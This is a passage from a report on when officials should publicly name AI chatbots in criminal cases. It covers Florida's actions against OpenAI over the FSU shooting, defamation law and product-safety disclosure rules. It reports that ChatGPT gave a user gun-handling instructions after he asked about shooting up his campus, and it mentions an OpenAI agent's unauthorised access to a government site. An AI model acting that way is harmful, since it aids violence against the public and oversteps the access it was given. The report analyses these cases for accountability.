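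Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether misuse rose after officials named an AI product. The Las Vegas case would be a good one to study because McMahill named ChatGPT at a known time on 7 January 2025 and the story spread quickly. OpenAI could compare the daily number of conversations about explosives that its systems flagged in the weeks before and after, using the same detection rules throughout and allowing for growth in its user base. It would also have to separate the effect of the name from that of the explosion, which had already been in the news for six days, by checking whether any jump on 1 January was followed by a second on 7 January.

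Even a second jump would not show that naming had helped criminals. Most of the new conversations might come from people who had just seen the news and were curious what ChatGPT would say. OpenAI would need to check how many of these people got a harmful answer and how many came back to ask for more. Outsiders can't check this with OpenAI's published figures, because its count of police referrals covers three months at once and its looser referral criteria could explain any rise.

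## Whether the authorities can say accurately what the product did

An official who names a chatbot usually adds something about what it did, even if only that it "helped" the suspect. Police can often get the name from an icon on a phone, but they need much more evidence to describe accurately what the chatbot did, and the company may hold some of that evidence.

### What an accurate statement needs

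The official has to know which product and model version the suspect used, what he asked and what it answered, whether its safeguards blocked any requests, whether he acted on the answers, and whether he could easily have found the same information elsewhere. The evidence usually comes from the suspect's devices, the company's records or the suspect himself.

| What officials need to know | Phone or computer | Company's records | Suspect's own account |
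|---|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | Usually the product, often not the version | Both, if the company logged them | Usually only the product |
| Questions and answers | Any chats still stored there | Any chats the company has kept, with times | Partial, from memory |
| Refusals by safeguards | Refusals the user saw | Internal alerts and staff reviews as well | Unreliable |
| Use of the answers | Purchases, photographs, movements | Follow-up questions | Sometimes the only direct evidence |
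| Availability elsewhere | Earlier searches for the same facts | Almost nothing | Where else he looked, if he is truthful |

A phone shows only what the user saw. In the Tumbler Ridge case, police could have read every message on the attacker's phone without learning that OpenAI's system had flagged her or that employees had argued about calling the police. If an app runs on another company's model, investigators may need records from both companies to establish which version was used. Company records are also incomplete, because they identify an account and not the person typing.

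The suspect may be the only one who knows whether an answer influenced him. Chail told police he gave himself up because he remembered a chatbot's reply, a motive no log could have shown. But a suspect may exaggerate a chatbot's influence to reduce his own blame, and police can't question a suspect who has died.

Investigators can't tell from any record whether the information was easy to find elsewhere. They have to look for it with an ordinary search engine and note how long that takes and how much the chatbot added. Officials seldom report doing this.

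### The Florida State University shooting

Florida officials had better evidence than most authorities do. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded at least five others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to Orlando Weekly, the local prosecutor's office gave reporters more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024. Outsiders can therefore compare what Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said about the messages with the ones those reporters published.

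Uthmeier said at a press conference on 21 April 2026 that ChatGPT "offered significant advice" to the shooter, and attributed the claim to "our initial review", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026). Gold (2026) quoted the claim for CNN in *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI* but left out that it came from an initial review.

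Uthmeier also said that the chatbot had advised the shooter on what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with which gun and whether a gun would be useful at short range (Costeines, 2026, *James Uthmeier Claims OpenAI, ChatGPT Aided FSU Mass Shooter*). According to Gold, he added that it had advised on when and where on campus the shooter would meet the most people.

The claim about ammunition is well supported. The state's lawsuit, *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), describes an exchange in which Ikner asked about loading one type of ammunition into a gun made for another. ChatGPT warned that this could damage the weapon or hurt the shooter, then told him about a "niche" product that would avoid the problem.

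The claim about the type of gun is weaker. Investigators say Ikner asked about the best gun, but neither Orlando Weekly nor WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) quotes an answer that recommends one. The closest is an offer to help him choose, with the question "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" In context, that reads more like an attempt to help him pick a gun than a safety check. Neither outlet quotes an exchange about short range, though they could easily have left one out.

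The published messages don't support Uthmeier's wording about the place. Ikner asked when the student union was busiest, so he had already chosen the building, or at least thought of it, before ChatGPT answered. In its complaint, the state quotes ChatGPT as answering that Friday evenings were "notably active". The shooting took place just before noon on a Thursday. The quoted sentence therefore doesn't show that Ikner followed ChatGPT's answer about the time, though the rest of that answer may have covered weekday lunchtimes.

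The most damaging evidence against ChatGPT is the order of the questions Ikner asked on the day of the attack. About two hours beforehand, he asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?" He then asked how many victims it took to get national coverage, and whether a shooting at the university would get it. ChatGPT answered both questions, then explained how to fire a shotgun and a Glock handgun. Orlando Weekly reported that at 11:54, three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to release the safety on a shotgun and got detailed instructions.

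The state's complaint gives a different order, with Ikner's question about a shooting at the university coming after the exchanges about ammunition and the student union. That order is more favorable to OpenAI, because ChatGPT would have answered those questions before the clearest warning sign appeared. Both news reports put the warning sign before the gun questions.

Safeguards did work at other times. When Ikner wrote about depression and loneliness, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a counsellor or a crisis line, WKMG reported. Neither news report suggests that it refused a question about guns on the morning of the attack.

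OpenAI said that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Its argument that the facts were publicly available is plausible for the gun questions, since a manufacturer's manual explains how a safety works. But ChatGPT, unlike a manual, had just received a question from Ikner about a shooting at his university, and OpenAI's reply doesn't address whether it should have noticed the pattern. Uthmeier's phrase "significant advice" implies that the answers made a difference, which the messages alone can't prove. The best evidence that Ikner used what he was told is his last question, which he asked three minutes before the attack.

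Based on the published messages, Uthmeier could have said that in the two hours before the shooting, the suspect asked ChatGPT about media coverage of such an attack, when the student union was busiest, and how his guns worked. He could have added that ChatGPT answered in detail, and that investigators did not yet know which answers the suspect had relied on. This statement would have been less quotable than "significant advice", but much harder for OpenAI to dispute.

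The complaint lists the models OpenAI has released, but its passages on Ikner don't identify the one that answered him, and several were in use during the 13 months of messages. Investigators can't identify it by asking ChatGPT the same questions now, because the models have changed. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has also had a memory feature since 2024 that tailors answers to a user's earlier conversations, so even the same model might have answered someone else differently.

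### Florida's actions against OpenAI

At the same press conference, Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation. It relies on a Florida law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Michigan Public reported that he acknowledged he didn't know whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

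His office published a list of what it had subpoenaed from OpenAI: policies and training materials on threats of harm and on cooperation with police, organisation charts for three dates, a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. These records could show what OpenAI's managers knew. The list doesn't include the model version behind Ikner's chats or any internal alerts about his account, which would show more about what the product did. Prosecutors may have obtained those separately.

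According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the investigation was still open on 1 June, when the state filed its civil suit. The suit alleges unfair and deceptive trade practices and a public nuisance, so most of it concerns how OpenAI designed and advertised ChatGPT.

The complaint is a poor guide to what ChatGPT told Ikner, even though state prosecutors had the messages. For the quotations, it cites a lawsuit that a victim's widow had filed three weeks earlier. It also combines, in one sentence, an exchange in which ChatGPT explained Ikner's Glock to him and another in which it recommended a rifle to someone who had mentioned school shootings. That person was a Mother Jones journalist simulating an attack, but readers can learn this only from the title of an article in a footnote. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT "advised" a suspect in the killing of two University of South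 Florida students on how to dispose of bodies, but quotes no answer and cites no source.

No court appears to have ruled on any of this. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In the latest reported ruling, in September, a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge found that state consumer-protection claims do not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because they rest on a breach of federal law. She also rejected the argument that federal law had displaced the state claims so completely that they counted as federal ones. The decision did not address ChatGPT's part in the shooting.

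In early September, Uthmeier said he would push for criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that the motion cites the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site, and risks to children. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

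Florida has filed a motion to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request is narrower than the headline. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

The widow's case might end without a finding on whether ChatGPT helped. OpenAI has raised a free-speech defence, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A court that accepted this defence could rule for OpenAI even if every quotation in her complaint were accurate.

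Ikner's trial could test some of the evidence sooner. Michigan Public reported that prosecutors had entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence by April 2026. That is under 2% of the total the reporters obtained, and the defence could introduce others. But *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that the court has postponed the trial from October 2026 to June 2027. Jurors will therefore first hear the messages more than a year after Uthmeier described them to the press.

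### Why counts of cases mislead

Florida's complaint lists several other killings and suicides in which people had used ChatGPT. The list may help to show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but it can't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its competitors. The state was suing OpenAI, so it had no reason to list cases involving other companies' products. The complaint also says that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida alone, and with that many users, several cases could occur even if it were no more dangerous than the others.

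In an invented example, Product A has 900 million users and 20 known criminal cases, or one for every 45 million users. Product B has 5 million users and two known cases, or one for every 2.5 million. A has ten times as many known cases as B, but its rate per user is one-eighteenth of B's.

Even this comparison is uncertain because it uses so few cases. If police had missed one of B's two cases, the ratio would be 9 instead of 18, and if they had found a third, it would be 27. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to about 74, so B still looks worse than A, but we can't tell by how much.

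True rates for real products are unknown, mainly because nobody knows how many crimes involved each one. A case is counted only if police find the chats, recognise the product and disclose it. For A and B to be equally risky in the example, police would have to be 18 times as likely to find and disclose a case involving B. That seems unlikely if A keeps good records and B keeps none, because police would miss more of B's cases. The real gap would then be more than 18-fold.

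User numbers are uncertain too. Companies may count weekly or monthly users, and one person may have several accounts. Users also differ greatly in how much they use a product. Ikner's conversations averaged more than 30 messages a day, counting both sides, while another user might ask for one recipe a month. A product with many heavy users could have a high rate per user and a low rate per conversation. And a product that attracts people who already want to commit crimes will have a high rate even if its safeguards are average.

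Mistakes in press coverage also end up in the counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents from news articles. *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), its entry on the Florida case, has a summary labeled "AI generated". The summary states as fact that Ikner carried out the attack after getting "tactical advice" from ChatGPT, though he had not been tried and the attorney general had described only an initial review. The OECD warns that entries don't represent its official views, but someone counting them would give this one the same weight as a case proved in court.

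### The cost of a mistake and the cost of waiting

When authorities name the wrong product, its producers can lose a lot of money. On 26 May 2011, during a deadly outbreak of E. coli in Germany, Hamburg's health minister announced that a laboratory had found the bacteria on cucumbers from Spain. Five days later she said that the strain on the cucumbers didn't match the one in patients. On 10 June, German authorities identified sprouts as the source. Spanish growers put their losses at about €200 million a week, and the European Union set aside €210 million to compensate vegetable growers across its member states.

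The laboratory correctly found a dangerous type of E. coli on the cucumbers, but it was not the strain that caused the outbreak. An official who finds ChatGPT on a suspect's phone could make a similar mistake by assuming that the current model gave the answers the suspect received, or that those answers led to the crime.

In June 2008, during a salmonella outbreak, the US Food and Drug Administration warned people in New Mexico and Texas, and then the whole country, not to eat certain raw tomatoes. It lifted the warning on 17 July. Growers estimated their losses at more than $100 million. Investigators found the outbreak strain on jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico but never on a tomato, though they didn't rule out that tomatoes had caused some of the early illnesses. Patients had eaten the peppers chopped up in dishes such as salsa, where tomatoes were easier to remember. Witnesses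 may likewise remember ChatGPT, the more familiar name, when the suspect used another chatbot.

Naming the wrong product also leaves people using the one that caused the harm. While Germans avoided cucumbers, some kept eating contaminated sprouts. If police blamed the wrong chatbot, parents might move their children to the one that had encouraged the crime.

Waiting for certainty also carries risks. In an outbreak, people may keep eating contaminated food while officials stay silent, and a chatbot with a serious fault can go on giving harmful answers until its developer finds out. Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation a year after the Florida State shooting. During that year, OpenAI decided not to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. An early and accurate public account of the Florida messages might have made OpenAI more cautious about her, or it might have changed nothing.

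Officials can roughly weigh the harm of naming the wrong product against the harm of waiting. Suppose that naming the wrong product would do four times as much damage as a week's delay in naming the right one. If *p* is the probability that they have the right product, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − *p*) if they name it now and *p* if they wait a week. Naming it now is better only if *p* is above 80%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why one standard of certainty won't suit every case. Officials have time to check if the developer has already withdrawn the faulty model, since delay then does little harm, but they may have to speak while they are less sure if a companion app is still urging its users towards violence.

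The authorities can also be sure of what a suspect asked a product without knowing what effect its answers had. Once police had Ikner's messages, they could have announced, if the rules on pre-trial publicity allowed it, that he had asked ChatGPT about guns and the student union and that they had not yet established whether the answers helped him.

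## Defamation, fair trials and companies that have not been charged

The US Department of Justice has written rules on what federal prosecutors may say about people and companies they haven't charged, though it didn't write them with chatbots in mind. The most important is section 9-27.760 of the Justice Manual, the prosecutors' handbook. Under this section, part of the department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, prosecutors should "remain sensitive to the privacy and reputation interests of uncharged parties" in all public filings and proceedings.

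### What federal prosecutors may say

The rule is strictest when a defendant pleads guilty or a judge passes sentence. Prosecutors should not name a party that hasn't been publicly charged with the misconduct at issue unless they have "some significant justification". They also shouldn't describe it so specifically that anyone could work out the name, or get the defendant to identify it. A prosecutor with good reason to name the party needs approval before the hearing, except in an emergency, from the US Attorney, who heads the local office, or from an Assistant Attorney General. The Department suggests generic wording as the usual solution, such as "a Member of Congress" in a case about illegal payments to a politician.

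Prosecutors have more freedom when they have to prove a case. They may name an uncharged party without prior approval if a court orders it, or if naming the party would protect the integrity of the case or help them meet their burden of proof. Jurors in a conspiracy trial, for instance, may need to know who the other conspirators were. In less predictable situations, prosecutors should try to avoid "unnecessary public references to wrongdoing by uncharged parties".

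In February 2024 the Department added a passage on what its staff may say once a case is over, according to emptywheel's blog post *In Advance of Robert Hur Hit Job, DOJ Updated Public Identification Policy* (2024), which compares the two versions of the policy. Here too, staff need senior approval to identify an uncharged party. The deciding official may consider the party's privacy, safety and reputation, the effect on other investigations, public safety, and whether the public has "a significant need to know". Staff may give the name only if the government's interests "substantially outweigh" privacy and reputation, and they may disclose no more than those interests require.

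The new passage caused an argument almost at once. Special counsel Robert Hur had made unflattering remarks in a report about President Joe Biden, whom he did not charge. Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior Department official, defended the remarks by citing the new list of factors. Biden's lawyers replied that the passage was about whether to identify someone, not what officials could say about a person whose identity was already known. Their reading fits the text better, and under it the passage could help an official decide whether to name ChatGPT, but not whether to say that it "helped" a bomber.

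The Department of Justice covers press releases and press conferences in a separate chapter, the *Confidentiality and Media Contacts Policy*. Before charges, staff generally don't comment on an investigation unless the community needs reassurance or the public needs protection. Between charge and conviction, they should give the media only what is already in public documents such as the indictment.

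In practice, federal prosecutors decide whether to name a product when they draft the charges. The Pittsburgh office could say "ChatGPT" to reporters because the word was in the Dadig indictment. If the affidavit in the Palm Springs case mentioned only an AI chat application, the press officers who summarised it were supposed to do the same. That would explain why the two releases had identical wording, but not why the affidavit's author chose that wording.

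A company can't enforce either policy, because both are internal guidance, and the Department instructs its lawyers to oppose any attempt to litigate the *Principles*. Its own officials don't always accept the policies. *The Grand Jury is Not a Tool for Public Shaming* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes a member of the Department's "Weaponization Group" as saying of people under investigation that "if they can't be charged, we will name them". The policies also don't cover the Las Vegas sheriff or the district attorney in Acton, who work for local and state government.

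### The cases behind the rule

The Department's rule grew out of cases in which officials accused people of crimes without putting them on trial. In 1972 a federal grand jury in Florida investigated an alleged plot to cause riots at the Republican convention in Miami. Its indictment named ten people as conspirators but charged only seven of them. Two of the others, Robert Beverly and John Chambers, asked to have their names removed. While they were appealing, a jury acquitted all seven defendants.

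The government argued that the acquittal had cleared Beverly and Chambers too. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in *United States of America v. John K. Briggs et al* (1975), because the jury might have thought the two absent men were the real culprits. The judges ruled that the grand jury had exceeded its powers and denied the men due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. If the accusation was baseless, the grand jury should not have made it, and if there was enough evidence to charge the men, they should have had a trial. The indictment could also have called them "John Doe". The Ninth Circuit (1977) followed this decision in the case of a man whom a grand jury had named in a gambling indictment but not charged.

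In the next case, a prosecutor made the accusation instead of a grand jury. In 1980 two companies pleaded guilty in Dallas to bribing purchasing agents at the organisation that buys goods for shops on American military bases. In papers for both hearings, the prosecutor said the companies had also paid Edward Smith, the organisation's highest-ranking civilian, whom she had not charged. A lawyer who later represented Smith heard the accusation only because he was in the courtroom on other business. Newspapers repeated it, and Smith's employer suspended him from an executive benefits programme, citing only the accusation.

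In the Fifth Circuit's *In Re Edward S. Smith* (1981), the judges called the accusation against Smith "an official public smear" and ordered the clerk to strike his name from the records. They could see no legitimate purpose in the accusation, since the companies' guilty pleas didn't depend on it.

Smith won because he had nowhere to answer the accusation. George McLean, who made a similar request two years later, could defend himself at his own trial. Prosecutors had named him without charging him in a bribery case against his co-conspirator, a company, but they had already indicted him over the same events. For that reason, the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. International Harvester Company* (1983) left his name in the papers, though the judges wrote that they saw "little to justify such a practice".

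In *Mark T. Finn v. S. David Schiller* (1996), a prosecutor had filed an 83-page statement with a man's guilty plea. Only six pages were about the plea; in the rest, the prosecutor accused other people of fraud and named Mark Finn, a former member of a Virginia pension board, more than 370 times. A magazine then wrongly reported that Finn had pleaded guilty. The Fourth Circuit held that Finn could not sue the prosecutor for breaching grand jury secrecy, but that the trial court had to investigate the alleged breach and punish any it found.

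These decisions mostly protected individuals, but companies have won similar relief. In 1964 a federal court in Pennsylvania considered an antitrust indictment that named the American Society for Testing and Materials, a nonprofit corporation, without charging it. The judge ordered a note attached to the indictment so that it would not "improperly reflect on a corporation which is entitled to the presumption of innocence", as the Fifth Circuit recounted in *Briggs*. He also protected a business that the indictment named but did not charge.

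### A tool or an accusation?

In all of these cases, officials had accused the uncharged party of taking part in a crime. An official who says "the suspect used ChatGPT" accuses only the suspect.

American law on accomplices supports this distinction. Just Security describes how federal prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. But they won convictions against officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose staff had rewritten prostitution adverts to disguise them. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service it gave other customers, while Backpage had adapted its service to the crime. Saying that a bomber looked up fireworks on ChatGPT therefore doesn't imply that OpenAI committed a crime, any more than saying that a dealer sent pills by FedEx implies that FedEx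 did.

The Justice Manual is less clear about whether it protects the maker of a tool. Its passage on guilty pleas covers parties not charged with "the misconduct at issue", which suggests it means people suspected of wrongdoing. But its passage on closed cases refers only to "uncharged parties", which emptywheel takes to include witnesses, such as Biden's ghostwriter. On the broadest reading, the manual could protect every business that appears in a case file, including the carmaker and the shop that sold the fertiliser.

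The Department named the product in Pittsburgh but not in Palm Springs, so its practice doesn't settle how to read its rule. The narrow reading is more convincing, because the Department justifies the rule with decisions about people who had no chance to answer an accusation, and a company that nobody has accused doesn't need that chance.

An official can turn a tool into an accusation with a few extra words, as these invented statements about a shooting show.

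| Statement | What it implies about the company | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The suspect used ChatGPT." | The suspect was a user | The suspect's phone or account |
| "ChatGPT told him how to release the gun's safety." | Its product gave a particular answer | The chat log |
| "ChatGPT gave him significant help." | Its product contributed to the crime | The chat log, and proof of what he did with the answers |
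| "OpenAI knew he was dangerous and did nothing." | Its staff were at fault | The company's internal records |

Even the first statement can harm a company unfairly, because some listeners will assume that its chatbot urged the suspect on. Officials can be fairer by also saying what the suspect used it for, as long as they don't leave out anything worse.

### Suing for defamation in the United States

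Suppose a sheriff says that a killer used ChatGPT, but the killer actually used another chatbot. OpenAI could sue for defamation, but it would probably lose.

A defamation claim by OpenAI would first require a false statement of fact about the company, and naming its product by mistake would be one. If the sheriff had named the right product, OpenAI could not win a suit based on the name alone, because truth defeats a defamation claim. In the United States, a company suing over a matter of public concern usually has to prove that the statement was false. Small mistakes don't count, so getting the date of the conversation wrong wouldn't matter.

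The statement must also be the kind that damages a reputation. A definition quoted in *Briggs* covers statements that lower someone "in the estimation of the community" or deter other people from dealing with him. An accusation of crime generally qualifies, and the person accused need not prove a specific loss. A statement that a criminal used a product is much less clearly defamatory, and a judge might dismiss a case on that ground. But supporters of naming expect customers to leave a company after officials name its product. If they are right, a wrongly named company has a better argument that the statement deterred people from dealing with it.

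OpenAI would next have to show that the sheriff was at fault. A court would probably treat such a well-known company as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the sheriff knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Confusing two icons on a phone is careless, which isn't enough. The maker of an obscure app might count as a private figure and need to prove only negligence. Either company would also have to show what harm the statement caused, which is hard for a company already in the news over other cases.

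A statement can also mislead even if every word is accurate. A police chief might say, "He asked ChatGPT about guns, and two hours later his neighbour was dead", but leave out that ChatGPT refused to answer. Many American courts allow defamation claims over a false implication like this one, though some require proof that the speaker intended it. Vague language is harder to challenge. A court might regard "significant advice", the phrase Florida's attorney general used about ChatGPT, as an opinion. The claim that a chatbot recommended a particular gun is easier to test, because it can be checked against the chat log.

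Even if a company could prove all this, it might have nobody to sue. When a federal employee defames someone in the course of the job, a 1988 law makes the United States the defendant in the employee's place. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many lawsuits against the government, but the text published by GovInfo excludes any claim arising out of "libel, slander, misrepresentation, deceit". The company therefore can't recover damages from the employee or the government.

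Many states give senior officials, such as the attorney general, complete immunity for statements they make as part of their duties. Sheriffs and detectives may have only a conditional privilege, which they lose if they knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was. The officials who name products most freely may therefore have less legal protection than the federal lawyers who write "an AI chat application" instead of the product's name.

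In most states, newspapers and broadcasters have a separate defence for fair and accurate reports of an official's statement, even if the statement is mistaken. A newspaper that wrote "the sheriff said the suspect used ChatGPT" would normally be protected. The magazine that said Finn had pleaded guilty could not have relied on this defence, because no official had said so.

Because officials have immunity and the press has privilege, a company may get no compensation for a false statement, even if millions of people heard it. The company therefore relies on the official to check the facts first and correct any mistake. No general law requires a sheriff to warn the company before making a statement, although American product-safety law often requires advance warning to manufacturers.

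### Libel in England and Wales

English law makes it easier to sue for libel in one respect, because the defendant has to prove that the statement was true. But the Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants to show that the statement has seriously harmed their reputation or is likely to, and a business that trades for profit must also show that this harm has caused serious financial loss or is likely to. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI would struggle to show that one mistaken police statement had caused such a loss. A small companion app that lost half its subscribers in a week would have a stronger case.

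The police have no blanket exemption like the one in the Federal Tort Claims Act. They would usually rely on qualified privilege, which protects people who have a duty to pass on information to others with an interest in receiving it. They lose that protection if they act with malice, for example by saying something they know is untrue. The defence would work well for a warning to parents about an app that was still urging children to hurt themselves. It would be harder to use for a passing remark about the chatbot on a dead man's laptop, because the public has less need to know about that.

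Newspapers that fairly report a police notice also have qualified privilege under the Defamation Act 1996. They can lose it if the company asks them to publish a reasonable reply and they refuse. American law generally gives newspapers no such reason to publish a reply, and a prompt reply may help the company more than damages several years later.

### Reputation and due process

An American company that can't sue for defamation might claim instead that the official violated its right to due process. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's decision in *Paul v. Davis* (1976).

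Before Christmas 1972, two police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 shopkeepers a leaflet with photographs of "active shoplifters". One was of Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer. Police had arrested him for shoplifting the year before, but no court had decided whether he was guilty, and a judge dismissed the charge soon after the leaflet went out. Davis kept his job, though his supervisor warned him not to get into a similar situation again.

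The Court accepted that Davis might have an ordinary defamation claim under state law, but held that the Constitution doesn't protect reputation alone, "apart from some more tangible interests such as employment". The majority feared that otherwise almost any injury by a state official would become a constitutional case. Lawyers call this test "stigma-plus", because the victim must show damage to reputation plus the loss of some legal right or status. Critics attacked the decision from the start, but the Court later extended it. Mitnick cites one critic who called it "wholly startling".

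Organisations face the same obstacle. In *Paul* the justices discussed a 1951 case about groups that the US Attorney General had listed as communist. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that the groups' trouble attracting members and donations came from "sanctions applied by public disapproval, not by law". The same would be true of an AI company whose customers left after a press conference. The company would have a better claim if a state cancelled its contracts with the company without a hearing because of the sheriff's remarks.

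*Paul* also makes it harder to say how far *Briggs* and *Smith* reach. *Briggs* was decided a year before *Paul* and relied on a broader view of reputation than the Supreme Court accepted in *Paul*. *Smith* was decided five years after *Paul* and doesn't mention it, but Smith had lost benefits as well as his good name, so the result fits the stigma-plus test. Robbins argues in *Guilty Without Charge* that naming unindicted co-conspirators violates due process, and he too points to tangible losses, such as jobs and the practical chance to run for public office.

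An uncharged company's options depend on where officials accuse it. If prosecutors accuse it in a court filing, it can ask the judge to strike its name, as Smith did, because judges control their own records. They have no similar control over what a sheriff says at a press conference.

### The Maryland ruling of April 2026

The most recent major decision on naming uncharged people comes from Maryland. The state's attorney general had investigated child sexual abuse in the Catholic Archdiocese of Baltimore and written a report of about 450 pages. It relied heavily on documents that the archdiocese had handed over under grand jury subpoenas. Seventeen people who had not been indicted objected to having their names published. The report accused one of them of abuse and the rest of concealing it or letting it continue.

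Grand jury material is secret in Maryland unless a court finds a "particularized need" to disclose it. The attorney general argued that the public needed to hold these people accountable, and the trial court agreed for all but three of them. An appeals court said that the judge should have considered each person separately. On 27 April 2026, the Supreme Court of Maryland went further and ruled that public accountability never counts as a particularized need if the person objects, according to the Office of the State Reporter's *Amicus Curiarum* (2026), a digest of the state's court decisions.

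The court gave two main reasons. Secrecy protects people from public accusations they have no chance to contest in court, and it encourages witnesses to cooperate with grand juries. Bernstein, who represented some of the objectors, quotes the opinion as requiring that disclosure serve "an interest beyond the public's interest in learning the information".

David Lorenz, a member of the Abuse Survivors Coalition, disagreed, saying that "anybody with a child has an interest in knowing those names", according to WTOP's *Maryland Supreme Court*. Parents who want to know which chatbot encouraged a teenager could make a similar argument. The judges accepted that the public might benefit from knowing the names, but did not think this outweighed grand jury secrecy.

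Because the ruling was based on that secrecy, it has little bearing on most police statements. If Maryland detectives found ChatGPT on a suspect's phone during an ordinary search, the decision would not stop them from naming it. They might need a court's permission if they had learned about it only from records that OpenAI gave a grand jury. If the ruling protects companies as well as individuals, arguing that the public should judge OpenAI would not be enough to get that permission over an objection. The court didn't have to decide whether companies are protected, because all the objectors were individuals.

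The court's point about cooperation is a weak argument against naming a product. Officials could name ChatGPT without releasing anything from OpenAI's files.

### The defendant's trial

A living suspect has more to lose than the company does, and early publicity about a chatbot could help or hurt him at trial. Jurors who have read that a chatbot "advised" him may think it led a vulnerable man astray, and blame him less. Or they may take weeks of questions about weapons as proof that he planned the crime, which can mean a more serious charge and a longer sentence. The same messages could support either view, but a press conference usually presents only one.

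The Department of Justice forbids its staff to say anything with a substantial likelihood of "materially prejudicing" a case. Before a finding of guilt, they should generally not disclose a defendant's statements or discuss the evidence they expect to use. A chat log may fall under both restrictions, since the prompts are the defendant's own words and prosecutors may show them to the jury. The product's name alone is closer to the description of items seized during an arrest, which staff may release. The policy therefore gives staff a stronger reason to withhold the conversation than the name.

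Prosecutors can get round limits on pretrial statements quite easily. They are allowed to tell reporters the substance of charges set out in public documents, so if they quote a chat log in an indictment, they can repeat the quotation in a press release. Readers then see the messages prosecutors selected, months before the defence can show a jury the others.

The policy doesn't apply to Marian Ryan, the district attorney in Acton, but her remarks show the difference between naming the product and describing the case. A potential juror would learn almost nothing about the teenager's guilt from the word "ChatGPT". Her account of stories that seemed to relate to threats to his family was much more likely to influence a jury, and she could have named the product without it. Florida's attorney general took a bigger risk when he said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, because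 he implied that Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty, had committed murder.

Even when the suspect is dead, someone else may face trial. A jury in the Palm Springs case might have had to weigh the bomber's chatbot records when deciding whether Daniel Park had knowingly helped him.

English law restricts publicity earlier and more strictly. Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, the restrictions start when police make an arrest, if not before. Anyone who then publishes something that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to the trial can be guilty of contempt, even without intending to influence it. A report that police are examining a suspect's ChatGPT account would probably be safe, but a report that ChatGPT talked him into the crime might not be, because future jurors could read in it that he committed the crime and why.

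The European Union's 2016 directive on the presumption of innocence requires member states to ensure that public authorities don't refer to suspects as guilty before a court has convicted them. Authorities may still release information about a case when the investigation or the public interest strictly requires it. The directive covers only natural persons, meaning human beings, so a company couldn't rely on it even if it became a suspect itself. If police in an EU country announced before the trial that "the killer planned the murder with ChatGPT", the accused could complain under the directive about being called a killer, but OpenAI couldn't use it to object to the mention of its product.

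## How product-safety agencies decide when to name a manufacturer

A sheriff can name ChatGPT without notifying OpenAI first, but a federal official who wants to warn parents about a particular brand of cot usually has to give the manufacturer 15 days' notice. Officials who deal with dangerous products, contaminated food, traced guns and suspect banks have all had to decide when to name a company publicly, and their answers differ widely.

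| Area | Does the public normally learn the company's name? | Time the company gets first |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer products: official warnings | Yes, after notice | 15 days, and at least 5 days' further notice if the agency overrules an objection |
| US consumer products: complaints from the public | Yes | Usually 10 business days |
| US automated-driving crashes | Yes | None, because the company files the report itself |
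| US food poisoning outbreaks | Mainly when people can still protect themselves | No fixed period |
| US gun traces | No | Not applicable |
| UK financial investigations | Rarely | One business day under a plan that the regulator later revised and dropped |

### Consumer products and section 6(b)

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees toys, furniture, appliances and most other household goods in the United States. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what it can tell the public about them. The limits apply whenever people could readily work out who made the product, so the CPSC can't avoid them by leaving out the brand and describing the product exactly. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the procedure:

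1. At least 15 days before publishing, the CPSC sends the company a summary and gives it a reasonable opportunity to comment.
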